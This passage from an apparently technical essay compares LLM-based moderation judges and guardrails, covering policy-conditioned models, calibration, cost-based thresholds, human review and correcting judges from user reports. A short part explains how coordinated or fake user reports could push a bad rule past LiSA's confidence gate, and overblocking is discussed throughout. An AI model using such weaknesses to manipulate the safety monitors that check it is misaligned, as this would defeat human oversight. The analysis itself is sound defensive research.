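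For example, a model might reword "without giving a crisis line" in the timetable assistant's policy as "without providing a helpline number". If a reply tells the student to call a crisis line but includes no number, SafetyKit might accept it under the original wording but would flag it under the new wording. A person would have to decide which reading the policy's author meant, and would probably add "number" to the original.

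Most of CoPE's training labels therefore come from a GPT-4 system. If SafetyKit misinterprets an exception in the same way under both wordings, CoPE learns the error. The internal test sets came from the same process, so answers that repeat the error would probably be scored as correct.

### CoPE's results by subject

For the test, Chakrabarti and colleagues held back some of the content and some of the policy versions. The table compares CoPE with GPT-4o and Llama 3.1, an open general-purpose model with 8 billion parameters. All three models received the policy.

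| Test | CoPE precision | CoPE recall | CoPE F1 | GPT-4o F1 | Llama 3.1 F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech (internal) | 89% | 93% | 91% | 87% | 73% |
| Hate speech (ETHOS, a public dataset) | 80% | 88% | 84% | 84% | 74% |
| Toxicity | 93% | 87% | 90% | 75% | 49% |
| Sexual content | 96% | 83% | 89% | 82% | 64% |
| Self-harm | 83% | 93% | 88% | 88% | 70% |
| Harassment | 69% | 78% | 73% | 30% | 50% |

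Llama 3.1 is the most useful comparison because it is about the same size as CoPE and had no training in applying moderation policies. It caught 87% to 96% of violations, but its precision was between 33% and 62%. It seems to have flagged a lot of content that looked offensive but that the policy allowed, a mistake that contradictory examples are meant to prevent.

The paper reports evaluating all seven subjects but gives no scores for violent threats or drug sales. On ETHOS, whose labels came from outside the team, CoPE's F1 was 7 points lower than on the internal hate-speech test, and it no longer led GPT-4o. Both results would be expected if the internal tests favour a model trained on labels from the same source, although ETHOS may simply be harder.

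These scores also average over policies, so they don't show how often CoPE changes its verdict when it should. A more direct test would have the judge assess the same text under two policies that require different verdicts, as with the crisis-line reply. It would count a pair as correct only if both verdicts were right, so a judge that ignored the policy would score zero.

Chakrabarti and colleagues tested CoPE only in English, and only with policies on subjects it had trained on. The results are good evidence that a 9-billion-parameter model can apply a new hate-speech policy, but much weaker evidence that it could apply a policy on dismissive replies. If that policy allowed reassurance when there is a good reason for it, the model would also have to judge what is true, which CoPE's policies avoid.

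### Applying several policies at once

OpenAI tested its gpt-oss-safeguard models, released in October 2025, by giving them a text with several policies at once and asking for a verdict under each policy. A model scored a point for a text only if all of its verdicts matched the reference labels.

| Model | Texts with every verdict right |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's internal reasoning judge | 52.2% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3% |
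| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6% |
| GPT-5-thinking | 43.2% |
| gpt-oss-120b (no policy training) | 32.5% |
| gpt-oss-20b (no policy training) | 32.1% |

These scores are lower than the models' accuracy on individual policies because a text counts as correct only if every verdict is right. If a judge is right about each policy 90% of the time and its errors are independent, it will get every verdict right on 59% of texts with five policies and 35% of texts with ten. OpenAI doesn't say how many policies each text came with. Under the same assumption, the larger model's 46.3% would mean about 86% accuracy per policy if there were five, and about 93% if there were ten.

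OpenAI's small models beat GPT-5-thinking, which OpenAI calls especially surprising, but the 20-billion-parameter model won by only 0.4 points, and OpenAI gives neither the number of texts nor a margin of error. The comparison with the plain gpt-oss models is more informative, since each gpt-oss-safeguard model is a fine-tuned version of the gpt-oss model of the same size. Fine-tuning raised the scores on OpenAI's internal test by 11.5 and 13.8 points. On two public moderation datasets, where each model worked from OpenAI's own policies or a short prompt based on them, it raised F1 by only 2.5 to 4.2 points. The internal gains are larger partly because that test requires every verdict to be right, so a small improvement on each policy produces a large one in the score. OpenAI doesn't say whether the models had seen the internal test's policies during training.

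OpenAI reports that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still do better than these models. It gives no figures, but the admission is important because OpenAI developed the rival method. One likely reason for the difference is that a classifier can learn from the many small decisions in those labels that nobody wrote into the policy, which a judge given only the policy never sees. OpenAI suggests that a dedicated classifier may be worth the effort for more complex risks.

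### Shieldstral's neighbouring categories

Mistral's Shieldstral (August 2026) uses much shorter policies than CoPE does. Each is a single yes/no question, along with an instruction that sets how strict the judge should be.

The training data for *Shieldstral* included public safety datasets with different categories and labelling rules. The team turned them all into yes/no questions, pairing each harmful text with questions about harms it contained, answered "yes", and harms it didn't, answered "no". They also had an open language model check the public labels, and dropped any example where it disagreed with the label. This removes mistakes, but for a subjective criterion it would also remove many of the boundary cases.

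Public datasets rarely distinguish between similar harms, so the team generated about 4.4 million more examples. A language model took a harmless text and two neighbouring categories, rewrote the text to fit only one of them, and wrote a question about each category. One rewritten text proposes waiting until some people are asleep and then setting the place on fire. The answer is "yes" to the question about physical violence and "no" to the question about the neighbouring category. As with CoPE, the same content gets different labels depending on the question.

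The test reverses this arrangement by keeping the question the same and changing the text. One text matches the question, and the other contains a related harm that the question doesn't cover. For a question about deliberate physical harm, the second text might describe a kidnapping. A judge that flagged everything harmful would get the second text wrong. The table shows how different versions of the model did on a validation set built this way.

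| Version | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public data only | 62.7% | 90.8% | 46.0% | 61.1% |
| Public and generated data | 77.6% | 75.9% | 95.0% | 84.4% |
| Final merged model | 86.1% | 92.0% | 85.7% | 88.7% |

The 23-point rise in F1 from the generated data exaggerates the improvement. The base model flagged nothing and was right on 37.8% of items, so the other 62.2% must have been violations. A judge that always answered "yes" would therefore have had an F1 of about 77%. With the generated data, the model became much more likely to answer "yes", and the reported figures imply that it wrongly flagged about half of the texts that didn't match the question.

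The team corrected most of this by merging the weights of three models: the version with generated data (60%), the public-data version (30%) and a general-purpose chat model (10%). The share of wrongly flagged texts fell to roughly 13%. On Aegis 2.0, a public safety benchmark, the merged model's F1 was 88.0%, compared with 88.5% for the public-data version and 87.1% for the version with generated data.

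The team designed the test categories separately from the training categories and used different language models to write the final test, but 10 of the 12 broad test categories loosely match training categories. Language models wrote all the texts, and each policy is a single question with no exceptions. Shieldstral's 91.3% on the final test shows that it can tell similar kinds of harm apart. The score gives little evidence of whether the model could apply a page-long policy on dismissive replies, where many verdicts depend on the exceptions.

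### Giving the same verdict when only the wording changes

A judge that follows its policy closely could also change its verdicts in response to harmless rewording. Lim, Choi and Kim (2026), in *Reliable to Expressive*, tried to prevent this by training a 12-billion-parameter judge on many versions of its policy, which they call a rubric.

The researchers started with about 28,000 examples that used fixed policies written by people. For about 27,000 others, drawn mainly from the BeaverTails dataset, they gave GPT-4.1 a prompt, a reply and its human label, and had it write a short policy that justified the label. They then had a judge apply each generated policy to its own example, and discarded the policy if the verdict didn't match the label.

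The order of the training data mattered. For the first two of ten passes, the model saw only the fixed policies. The share of generated policies then rose by 10 percentage points with each pass, reaching 80% in the last. The researchers call this a "reliable-to-expressive" curriculum because it starts with the cleanest data and later adds data that is more varied but less reliable.

The judge was tested on 520 replies about finance, using three policies. With one policy, it decided whether a reply carried out a harmful behaviour; with another, whether the reply broke a stated safety policy; and with the third, whether the reply helped someone reach a malicious financial goal.

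| Judge | Accuracy under the three policies | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 75.0%, 59.6%, 84.2% | 24.6 points |
| Gemma 3 12B, before training | 91.4%, 85.2%, 86.0% | 6.2 points |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 92.7%, 92.2%, 94.6% | 2.4 points |
| Trained on fixed policies only | 93.2%, 91.7%, 92.4% | 1.4 points |
| Fixed and generated policies mixed throughout | 92.8%, 89.8%, 89.2% | 3.6 points |
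| Curriculum | 94.2%, 94.1%, 94.9% | 0.8 points |

Llama Guard 3's results are a useful warning about giving a new policy to a guardrail with fixed categories. The curriculum's advantage is less certain, because the main results come from a single training run and the difference between a range of 1.4 points and one of 0.8 is three or four replies out of 520.

A bigger problem is that the correct labels were the same under all three policies. A judge that ignored the policy and applied one good standard to every reply would have a range of zero. The test can therefore show that a judge is consistent, but not that it follows its policy. The same is true of a second test, in which accuracy stayed between 94.8% and 95.0% across three rewordings of the finance policy.

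The training data has a similar weakness. GPT-4.1 wrote each policy to fit an existing label, so no reply had different labels under different policies. The wording of a generated policy may also have revealed the label. Lim and colleagues attribute the poor results of mixing in generated policies throughout to noise in those policies, but the model could also have done poorly because it learned to guess the label from the policy's wording.

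The judge's verdict on the crisis-line reply should change when the counselling service's policy replaces the timetable assistant's, and contradictory examples train it to do this. The verdict should stay the same when someone only tidies up a policy's wording, so the training data also needs reworded policies with unchanged labels.

### Does the skill carry over to new kinds of policy?

An experiment in *UNIGUARD* (Pham, Vu and colleagues, 2026) gives some reason to doubt that training on written policies teaches a general skill that carries over to policies from other sources. They trained a 0.6-billion-parameter guardrail on 1,000 safety cases, each presented in several forms, such as a conversation or a record of an agent's actions. In one version of the experiment, they added training data based on policies from PolicyGuardBench, a benchmark for judging whether an agent's actions broke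 a given policy. They then measured F1 on three benchmarks.

| Model | PolicyGuardBench | DynaBench | ATBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| UniGuard | 64.78% | 74.93% | 66.40% |
| UniGuard with added policies | 70.26% | 75.32% | 66.54% |
| PolicyGuard-4B | 87.59% | 72.00% | 7.05% |
| DynaGuard-4B | 59.25% | 75.50% | 60.47% |

The added policies raised the PolicyGuardBench score by 5.5 points, but they came from that benchmark's own training set. There was little reason to expect a gain on ATBench, which tests whether a guardrail can spot unsafe behaviour by agents and doesn't depend on a supplied policy. DynaBench is a better test of transfer because each of its cases comes with its own policy, and the score rose by 0.4 points on that benchmark.

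The specialised guardrails show a similar pattern. DynaGuard, which was trained to apply user-written policies, scored 59.25% on PolicyGuardBench, about the same as Llama Guard 3 (59.53%). The benchmarks also differ in format, so DynaGuard's errors may come from misreading the records of agents' actions rather than the policies.

The experiment shows that a higher score on one policy benchmark can come from learning that benchmark's kind of policy. It doesn't refute CoPE's method, because Pham and colleagues used a much smaller model and don't describe training it on the same content with opposite labels. UniGuard also did nearly as well as DynaGuard on DynaBench before it was trained on any of these policies. That left little room for improvement, and it suggests that a general sense of what is harmful may account for much of the score on that benchmark.

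*SafePyramid* (2026) tested a wider range of systems on policies supplied in the prompt and concludes that 10 leading general-purpose models and 5 policy-configurable guardrails "remain far from reliable". They had most trouble when one rule depended on another and when a policy defined new concepts. A realistic "dismissive" policy would do both, since it might accept a refusal only if it comes with information on where to get help, and it would need its own definition of a "hint of suicide". Checking one rule at a time improved the results, which suggests that developers should split a long policy into separate questions if there is time to ask them all.

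A newer CoPE model could do that with less computation. Zentropi's announcement *Meet CoPE-B-S1* (22 October 2026) describes an open model that answers many policy questions in a single pass. Its serving software processes a long policy once and reuses the result for each new item. According to Zentropi, when a model answers several questions in one prompt, its verdict on one policy can affect its verdict on another. The company says it trained the new model to keep the answers independent, but it still recommends rerunning uncertain cases one question at a time before taking a sensitive action.

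Zentropi reports a score of 0.766 for CoPE-B-S1 on its policy-steerability benchmark, compared with 0.634 for the earlier CoPE-B-A4B, and calls the new model the most steerable of its size. The scores are good evidence that CoPE-B-S1 improves on its predecessor by Zentropi's own measure. But Zentropi both trained the model and built the benchmark, so the claim about all models of that size needs independent results on policies Zentropi didn't write.

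### What the policy leaves out

The main advantage of a policy-conditioned judge is that the developer can change its standard by editing the policy. Suppose the policy's owner decides that a refusal is acceptable only if it tells the user where to get help. The developer can add a sentence saying so, rather than relabel the affected training examples and retrain the model, as a judge with a fixed standard would require. One model can also serve both the counselling service and the timetable assistant, and a small company can try out a policy before collecting any training labels.

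The developer still has to test each change to the policy, because a new sentence may affect verdicts that nobody meant to alter. Lim and colleagues suggest rerunning past cases under the revised policy and examining the verdicts that changed. Experts also need to update the evaluation set, as they would for any other judge.

Chakrabarti and colleagues warn that governments could use a cheap judge to suppress political speech, because its policy is easy to change. They suggest licence terms that forbid mass surveillance, but acknowledge that these are hard to enforce.

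A policy-conditioned judge can't apply a standard that the policy's author couldn't put into words. If the policy covers only what a reply should mention, a judge that follows it perfectly will pass a reply that mentions all of the student's problems but reads like a form letter. Training the judge to follow policies better won't fix this, because it already followed this one correctly.

CoPE's training may make the problem worse. Chakrabarti and colleagues chose contradictory labels so that the model couldn't fall back on a general sense of what seems offensive. This makes sense for a ban on drug sales, where the platform wants the model to apply the platform's rule and not its own opinion. But when the criterion is "dismissive", much of what the developer wants is a general sense of how people respond to coldness, which a judge trained on people's direct verdicts can partly learn from the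 labels.

Examples in the policy can make up part of the difference. CoPE's policies already include borderline cases, and a developer could add the form-letter reply with a note that it is a violation. But a judge that has seen one such reply may not recognise the next, and a policy with too many examples becomes slow to process and hard to maintain.

For the dismissive-reply judge, a policy-conditioned model is probably the better choice at the start, when the policy changes every week and there are few labels. It also suits the parts of the criterion that rarely need interpretation, such as mocking the user or leaving out a crisis line. Once the policy has settled and experts have labelled several thousand replies, the developer should train a judge on those labels and compare the two. If the policy-conditioned judge matches labels assigned under the policy but misses replies that people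 who haven't read the policy find dismissive, the policy has left something out. The developer can then try to write the missing part into the policy, or use the judge trained on labels to catch those replies.

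## Setting the threshold and correcting the judge after release

The developer must choose how high a judge's score has to be before the system acts. Shieldstral's default threshold is 0.5, which is the best choice only if the score is a true probability and a false positive is as harmful as a false negative. Usually neither condition holds.

### Calibration

A judge is calibrated if its scores match the frequency of violations. Of the replies it scores at about 0.7, 70% should be violations.

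Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, tested nine guardrail models on 12 benchmarks. They grouped each model's verdicts by confidence, meaning the probability that the model gave to its own verdict. A score of 0.06, for example, is 94% confidence in "acceptable". They then calculated the expected calibration error:

ECE = Σ (n / N) × |accuracy − average confidence|

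Here n is the number of verdicts in a group, N is the total, and the sum is over the groups. Suppose a judge gives 200 verdicts with an average confidence of 95%, of which 80% are right, and 100 verdicts with an average confidence of 65%, of which 65% are right. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 15 points and zero, so the error is 10 points.

WildGuard had the lowest average calibration error on user messages, at 14.4 points, and MD-Judge had the lowest on replies, at 11.4 points. The models were mostly overconfident. Accurate models could also be badly calibrated. WildGuard had an F1 of 92.8% but a calibration error of 34.9 points on messages designed to get around a chatbot's safety training. These models date from 2023 and 2024, so newer ones may do better, but a developer can easily check this with the evaluation set.

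A common repair is temperature scaling, which divides the gap between the judge's two raw values by a number T:

s = 1 / (1 + exp(−(z_yes − z_no) / T))

The developer chooses the T that makes the scores best fit a set of labelled cases. With a gap of 4, the score is 0.98 when T is 1 and 0.88 when T is 2. Changing T doesn't change how the replies rank, so the judge gets no better at telling them apart, but its scores become more accurate as probabilities. Liu and colleagues found that this method worked better for replies, while contextual calibration worked better for user messages. Contextual calibration measures how much a model favours one answer when it has no real content to judge, then corrects for that, and it needs no labelled cases.

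When the criterion is subjective, the developer must also decide what the judge's probability should measure. A judge trained on the experts' final labels estimates the chance that the experts would call a reply dismissive. A judge trained on soft labels estimates the share of annotators who would. The second judge can therefore give a reply 0.6 even when the experts are certain to flag it.

### Choosing the threshold from the costs

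Let p be the calibrated probability that a reply is a violation, C_FN the cost of letting a violation through, and C_FP the cost of flagging an acceptable reply. Correct decisions cost nothing. If the system flags the reply, it makes a mistake with probability 1 − p, so the expected cost is (1 − p) × C_FP. If it lets the reply through, the expected cost is p × C_FN. Flagging is cheaper when

(1 − p) × C_FP < p × C_FN

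which rearranges to

p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

If both mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 0.5. If a missed violation is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 1 / (1 + 9) = 0.1. The judge should then flag a reply with a 15% chance of being dismissive. Counting a false alarm as a loss of 1, flagging the reply has an expected loss of 0.85, while letting it through has an expected loss of 1.35.

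The formula uses only the ratio between the harm of missing a violation and the harm of blocking a good reply, so the developer doesn't need to put a dollar value on a dismissive reply. The developer can ask the policy's owner how many good replies she would block to stop one that ignores a hint of suicide. If she gives a much lower number for a reply that is merely curt, the two kinds of violation need separate scores and thresholds.

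The ratio also depends on what a flag does. Blocking a good reply leaves a distressed user with nothing, while having the chatbot try again delays the reply by a second or two. The same judge could therefore trigger a retry at a threshold of 0.05 and a block at 0.6.

If the scores aren't calibrated, the developer can skip the formula and instead weight the evaluation set to match real traffic, try every threshold on it, and keep the one with the lowest total loss from errors.

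### Why most flags can be wrong

Suppose 1% of replies are dismissive, and the judge catches 90% of them but wrongly flags 5% of the rest. Out of 10,000 replies, it would flag 90 of the 100 dismissive ones and 495 of the 9,900 acceptable ones. Only 90 of its 585 flags, or about 15%, would be right.

In general, if π is the share of violations in traffic and F is the false positive rate,

precision = π × recall / (π × recall + (1 − π) × F)

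The next table keeps recall at 90% and the false positive rate at 5%, and changes only how common violations are. It weights each miss at 9 and each false alarm at 1.

| Violations in traffic | Flags that are right | Cost per 10,000 replies with the judge | Cost with no judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 95% | 4,750 | 45,000 |
| 10% | 67% | 1,350 | 9,000 |
| 1% | 15% | 585 | 900 |
| 0.1% | 2% | 509 | 90 |

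The judge is still worth using at 15% precision, given the relative harm assumed here for missed violations and false flags. That precision is roughly what a threshold of 0.1 should produce, since the threshold accepts flags with only a 10% chance of being right. When violations are ten times rarer, the same judge with the same threshold does more harm than good.

Rarity also distorts the scores of a judge trained on a balanced set, in which half the examples were violations. To convert such a score to real traffic, the developer works with odds, p / (1 − p):

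odds in traffic = odds from the score × π / (1 − π)

A score of 0.9 means odds of 9. If 1% of real replies are dismissive, the odds fall to 9 × 1/99, or about 0.09, a probability of about 8%. To flag every reply with at least a 10% chance of being dismissive, this judge needs a score threshold of about 0.92. A threshold of 0.1 would flag far too many replies. The conversion assumes that dismissive and acceptable replies in traffic resemble those in the training set, which is doubtful if the training set contains many boundary cases.

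### Sending boundary cases to a person

A single threshold sorts every reply into one of two groups, even when the reply's score is close to the threshold. The developer can instead set two thresholds and handle replies that score between them separately.

Human reviewers can decide the uncertain cases. Suppose a false alarm has a loss of 1, a miss 9 and a review 0.3, and that reviewers are always right. If p is the probability that a reply violates the criterion, the expected loss is 9p for letting it through and 1 − p for blocking it. Letting it through is then better than review when p is below about 0.03, and blocking it is better when p is above 0.7. Replies in between should go to a reviewer. With a criterion like "dismissive", reviewers will disagree about many of these replies, so the range worth reviewing is narrower than this calculation suggests.

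Time limits human review more than cost does. According to Google's *How automation is used in content moderation*, the company uses AI and human evaluation to review advertisements, most of them within one business day. That is too slow for someone in a live conversation who can't see the point of anything. A person can take over the chat if one is available. Otherwise, human review only helps correct the judge for later conversations.

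### A middle label

Qwen3Guard, a family of guardrail models from Alibaba, has a middle label for content whose harmfulness depends on context or on whose policy applies. The three possible labels are "safe", "controversial" and "unsafe". Few training examples were naturally controversial, so, as the Qwen Team describes in the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), the developers produced the label from disagreement between models:

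1. They split about 1.19 million training examples into two halves, A and B.
2. On half A, they trained two models with different proportions of safe and unsafe examples. This made one model strict and the other loose.
3. Both models labelled half B. Where they disagreed, the example became "controversial".
4. The team then swapped the halves and repeated the process, and finally used a larger model to clean up the labels.

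The report is inconsistent about step 2. It first says that doubling the share of safe examples makes a model more permissive, but then says the strict model was the one with extra safe examples. The first account makes more sense, because a model trained on fewer violations should flag fewer.

A developer can treat "controversial" as unsafe (strict mode) or as safe (loose mode). The table gives F1 for the 4-billion-parameter model on four sets of user messages.

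| Benchmark | No middle label | Strict mode | Loose mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToxicChat | 71.1% | 66.2% | 80.9% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 70.2% | 67.9% | 80.2% |
| Aegis | 86.1% | 90.9% | 75.3% |
| WildGuard test | 87.7% | 88.5% | 84.5% |

The gains of about 10 points on the first two benchmarks come from matching their permissive labels, and the gain on Aegis comes from matching its strict ones. This is good evidence that much of a guardrail's apparent inaccuracy is a difference in policy.

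The published averages overstate the model's performance because the Qwen Team counts whichever mode scored higher on each benchmark. On English user messages, this gives the 8-billion-parameter model an average of 90.0%, compared with 87.0% for PolyGuard, the best competitor. In either mode alone, it averages about 86%. A developer can use a small labelled sample to choose a mode, but has to choose before seeing the rest of the traffic.

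The middle label works much like a pair of thresholds on an ordinary score. Models often disagree on different cases than people do, so the developer could make the middle label for "dismissive" more meaningful by training on replies that annotators disagreed on.

### Advice instead of a block

*Guardian-as-an-Advisor* (Huang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) proposes that a guardrail should advise the main model rather than overrule it. Its 7-billion-parameter model, GuardAdvisor, reads the user's message and writes a label and a short explanation. If GuardAdvisor flags a concern, the system adds the explanation to the message before the main model answers. GuardAdvisor flags harmful messages, as well as harmless ones that are garbled or ask for information the main model can't access, such as live weather.

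As a detector, it was about as accurate as WildGuard. It correctly classified 95.1% of harmless messages and 86.0% of harmful ones, compared with 91.7% and 89.1% for WildGuard. To test the advice, Huang and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini answer the same messages with and without it, then had a judge model pick the better answer.

| Type of message | Better with advice | Better without | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
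| Garbled text | 63.1% | 34.3% | 2.6% |
| Requests beyond the model's abilities | 68.8% | 28.0% | 3.2% |

These messages were all harmless, so the win rates show that advice can improve ordinary answers. They don't show that advice is as safe as a block. For harmful messages the researchers offer a proof instead of a measurement:

risk with advice ≤ risk with a block + β

β is the chance that the main model gives a harmful answer despite the warning. They argue that a specific explanation makes β very small, but they didn't measure it. It is certain to be zero only if the system forces the main model to refuse, which is a block again. Their claim that advice reduces unnecessary refusals rests on two worked examples, one about a romantic story and the other about human reproduction.

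The advisor adds an estimated 2% to 10% to the response time, depending on how many messages are harmful. That estimate assumes the system answers a second time only for harmful messages. It also does so when a harmless message gets a note, so delays would be longer on a service whose users make many typing mistakes.

Advice suits "dismissive" better than it suits bomb-making. Suppose the judge flags a draft and the chatbot receives this advice: "The user may be hinting at suicide, and this reply doesn't respond to that." If the judge is wrong, the user gets a slightly more careful reply, so the harm of a false alarm might be 0.1 instead of 1. Even if advice fixed only half of the dismissive drafts, it would be worth giving whenever p × 4.5 exceeds (1 − p) × 0.1, where p is the probability that the draft is dismissive. That happens when p is above about 0.02. The developer could give advice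 above that threshold and block only the replies that still score high after the rewrite.

### Learning from user reports with LiSA

Once the judge is live, users start to report its mistakes. These reports are few, and the developer can't choose which cases they cover, as it could when labeling data before release. *LiSA* (Kim, Miculicich and colleagues, 2026) describes a system from Google and Seoul National University that turns such reports into written rules for a guardrail in daily rounds, without retraining it.

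During the day, the guardrail allows or refuses each action by an AI agent, and the system stores reported mistakes with their corrected labels. At the end of the day, a larger model reads the new reports and writes up to three broad rules, each recommending "allow" or "refuse". One rule allows people in confidential jobs to share information that is already public. A program merges rules that mean nearly the same thing and adds up the evidence for and against them.

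Broad rules fail where similar cases have different labels, so the program also groups similar reported cases. For each group that contains both labels, it writes a pair of local rules describing how the acceptable cases differ from the unacceptable ones. In one example, telling someone that a friend had attended a public lecture was acceptable, but revealing that he had gone to a meeting of a radical fringe group was not. For dismissive replies, the program might write that giving a crisis-line number is usually acceptable, but not when the user has just said that she called it.

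The next day, the system looks up at most two broad and two local rules for each new case. The guardrail checks whether each rule applies and then decides. If the system finds no usable rule, the guardrail decides as it did before.

### How LiSA decides when to trust a rule

A broad rule based on one report may be unreliable, so LiSA calculates a confidence for each rule from the number of cases that support it, s, and the number that contradict it, c. With a uniform prior over the rule's true reliability, the posterior is Beta(1 + s, 1 + c). LiSA uses a low quantile of this posterior as the rule's confidence, so the true reliability is probably higher.

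With a 10% quantile, there is a 10% chance that the rule is less reliable than its confidence suggests. When nothing contradicts the rule, the calculation is simple:

confidence = 0.1^(1 / (s + 1))

| Supporting cases | Contradicting cases | Share in support | Confidence (10% quantile) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 100% | 0.32 |
| 4 | 0 | 100% | 0.63 |
| 10 | 0 | 100% | 0.81 |
| 10 | 1 | 91% | 0.71 |

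An uncontradicted rule has a raw share of 100% whether it has one supporting report or ten, but its quantile is higher with ten. LiSA uses the stricter 5% quantile as a rule's confidence and shows a broad rule to the guardrail only if that confidence is at least 0.55. An uncontradicted rule passes after five supporting cases, and a rule with one contradiction needs about seven supporting cases. The developer can set different thresholds for "allow" and "refuse" rules, although Kim and colleagues didn't show that this controls the balance of errors. LiSA doesn't apply the threshold to local rules, because their purpose is to show the guardrail that the evidence conflicts.

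The starting counts weaken this protection. A new rule's supporting count includes every report from that day with the same corrected label, even reports on other subjects. If eight users report wrongly refused actions and one reports a wrongly allowed action, a new "allow" rule starts with eight cases for it and one against. It passes the gate immediately, even if only one of the eight reports was relevant to the rule.

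### LiSA's results

Kim and colleagues tested LiSA on two privacy benchmarks and one about harmful requests to agents. They simulated 5 to 10 days of use, with 50 or 60 cases a day, and measured F1 (averaged over the two labels) on separate cases. They flipped some of the reported labels at random to imitate unreliable users. The table shows final-day averages with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite as the guardrail. Synapse and ReasoningBank were built for other tasks, so the researchers adapted them.

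| Method | What it keeps from reports | No labels flipped | 10% flipped | 20% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | Nothing | 0.818 | 0.818 | 0.818 |
| AGrail | A checklist | 0.857 | 0.846 | 0.832 |
| Synapse | Individual cases | 0.891 | 0.878 | 0.863 |
| ReasoningBank | Broad rules | 0.936 | 0.882 | 0.857 |
| LiSA | Gated broad rules and local rules | 0.962 | 0.933 | 0.917 |

Broad rules alone did well with clean reports but lost most of their advantage with noisy ones, because one wrong label can produce a rule that causes many later errors. Storing individual cases limits the damage, but the guardrail also learns less.

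With clean reports, removing LiSA's local rules lowered F1 from 0.962 to 0.931, while removing its gate lowered F1 only to 0.959. The gate mattered much more when 20% of labels were flipped. F1 was then 0.854 without a gate, 0.883 with a gate based on the raw share of support, and 0.917 with one based on the quantile.

The quality of the rules also depends on the model that writes them. When Flash-Lite replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro in that role, F1 fell from 0.962 to 0.915. A small guardrail can learn this way, but it needs help from a large model every night. It also has to write out its reasoning about the retrieved rules before each verdict, so LiSA is a poor fit for a guardrail with a 100-millisecond time limit.

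The simulation was easier than real use. Each method received a report on every case it got wrong, and the flipped labels were random, so they tended to cancel out as evidence accumulated. Real users don't report most mistakes, and the ones they do report are skewed in particular directions. The quantile doesn't protect against this because it treats every report as independent evidence. Five people with the same grievance, or one person with five accounts, could be enough to get a bad rule past the gate.

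### Why user reports mislead

People report the problems they notice and care about. A user whose question gets blocked knows at once that something went wrong, but someone who receives a cold reply on a terrible day may just close the window without reporting it, even though the dismissive-reply judge was meant to protect users like her.

Suppose that in one month the judge wrongly blocks 300 good replies and misses 100 dismissive ones. If 10% of the users whose replies were blocked complain, but only 2% of those who received dismissive replies do, the developer gets 30 reports of overblocking and 2 of misses. These reports make the judge look far too strict. But if a miss does nine times as much harm as a false alarm, the misses did three times as much harm in total. A developer who kept adjusting the threshold until complaints stopped would end up with a judge that let almost everything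 through.

Reports are still the best source of errors that nobody thought to look for. The developer should use them to discover kinds of mistakes, then measure how common each kind is in a random sample of traffic labelled by experts. The same sample shows how many mistakes of each kind went unreported. Experts should also label each reported case before the developer acts on it, because a reply that follows the policy can still upset a user.

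### Changing memory, policy or weights

Suppose the experts confirm that the chatbot keeps giving a crisis-line number to people who have already called it, and that the judge lets this through. The developer can rewrite the policy, retrain the judge's weights, or add examples to a memory that the judge consults.

The memory of stored examples is usually the quickest part to change. *Google Ads Content Moderation with RAG* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that uses retrieval-augmented generation to classify ads. It retrieves examples and explanations relevant to a new ad and adds them to the prompt of a language model, which then classifies the ad. To enforce the policy against a new kind of violation, the team adds examples instead of training a new classifier. Li, Xiao and colleagues report that this takes "O(1) days", meaning a few days at most, and that the system both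 remembers known violations and generalises to new ones better than traditional models.

A bad entry in memory mostly affects cases that resemble it, and the developer can delete it. But memory fills up with entries that overlap or conflict, and the judge can't use an entry that the search doesn't find.

Changing the policy text is almost as fast and covers cases that look nothing like the reported one, but a careless sentence can change the verdict on any content. *Zero-Shot Image Moderation in Google Ads with LLM-Assisted Textual Descriptions* (2025), by much of the same Google team, describes a middle route in which people write and refine descriptions of forbidden images and the system compares each ad with them. A new description can extend enforcement without retraining.

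Retraining is the slowest way to correct a judge. *Summarize, Judge, Refine* (2026) estimates that it takes several weeks for a full system that handles text and images, including data collection and labelling. The paper proposes having one model summarise the content in words and a separate text-only model apply the policy, so that a policy change requires retraining only the second. Retraining can change any verdict, and the developer can't tell which ones from reading the new weights, so every test has to be rerun. The advantage is that the retrained judge doesn't need a search step or a longer prompt.

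*CaseLaw* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared the three approaches on posts from the Chinese social network Xiaohongshu that set men and women against each other. The paper's own system stores 40,000 labelled cases and finds the 16 most similar to a new post. Each of these votes for its label if its similarity to the post meets that case's own threshold, which is higher for cases whose hostility is only implied. If no case meets its threshold, a person decides.

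The researchers then changed the policy, which changed the labels of 20% of the posts. The table shows recall averaged over four levels of risk.

| Method | Old policy | New policy |
|---|---|---|
| Policy in the prompt | 49.8% | 46.1% |
| Fine-tuned model | 76.6% | 65.6% |
| CaseLaw, with updated cases | 83.9% | 82.8% |

The comparison makes the update look easier than it was. If the changes were spread evenly, experts relabelled about 8,000 of the 40,000 stored cases. The fine-tuned model's performance would be expected to drop if it had learned from the old labels, and a developer could retrain it on the 8,000 new ones. CaseLaw saves the training time, but labelling is most of the work. The low scores for putting the policy in the prompt come from a general-purpose model with no training on the task, so they are weak evidence about policy-conditioned judges.

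For the crisis-line problem, I would start by storing a few confirmed cases in the judge's memory on the first day, then add a sentence to the policy once its owner has agreed on the wording. At the next retraining, the developer can move the cases from memory into the training set. If a judge reads neither a policy nor stored cases, the developer can fix the problem only by retraining the judge or putting a separate check in front of it.

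### Has the standard changed, or the traffic?

Suppose experts judged 1% of replies dismissive last year and 2% this year. The chatbot may have got worse, or its users may be bringing it harder problems. The experts may also have become stricter, since criteria drift continues after release.

To separate these causes, the developer can mix a random sample of last year's replies with this year's and have the experts label them all without knowing which year each reply came from. If they now call 1.6% of the old replies dismissive, the stricter standard accounts for 0.6 points of the increase and the change in traffic for the other 0.4. CaseLaw's test isolates the effect of a changed standard, because only the policy changed and the posts stayed the same.

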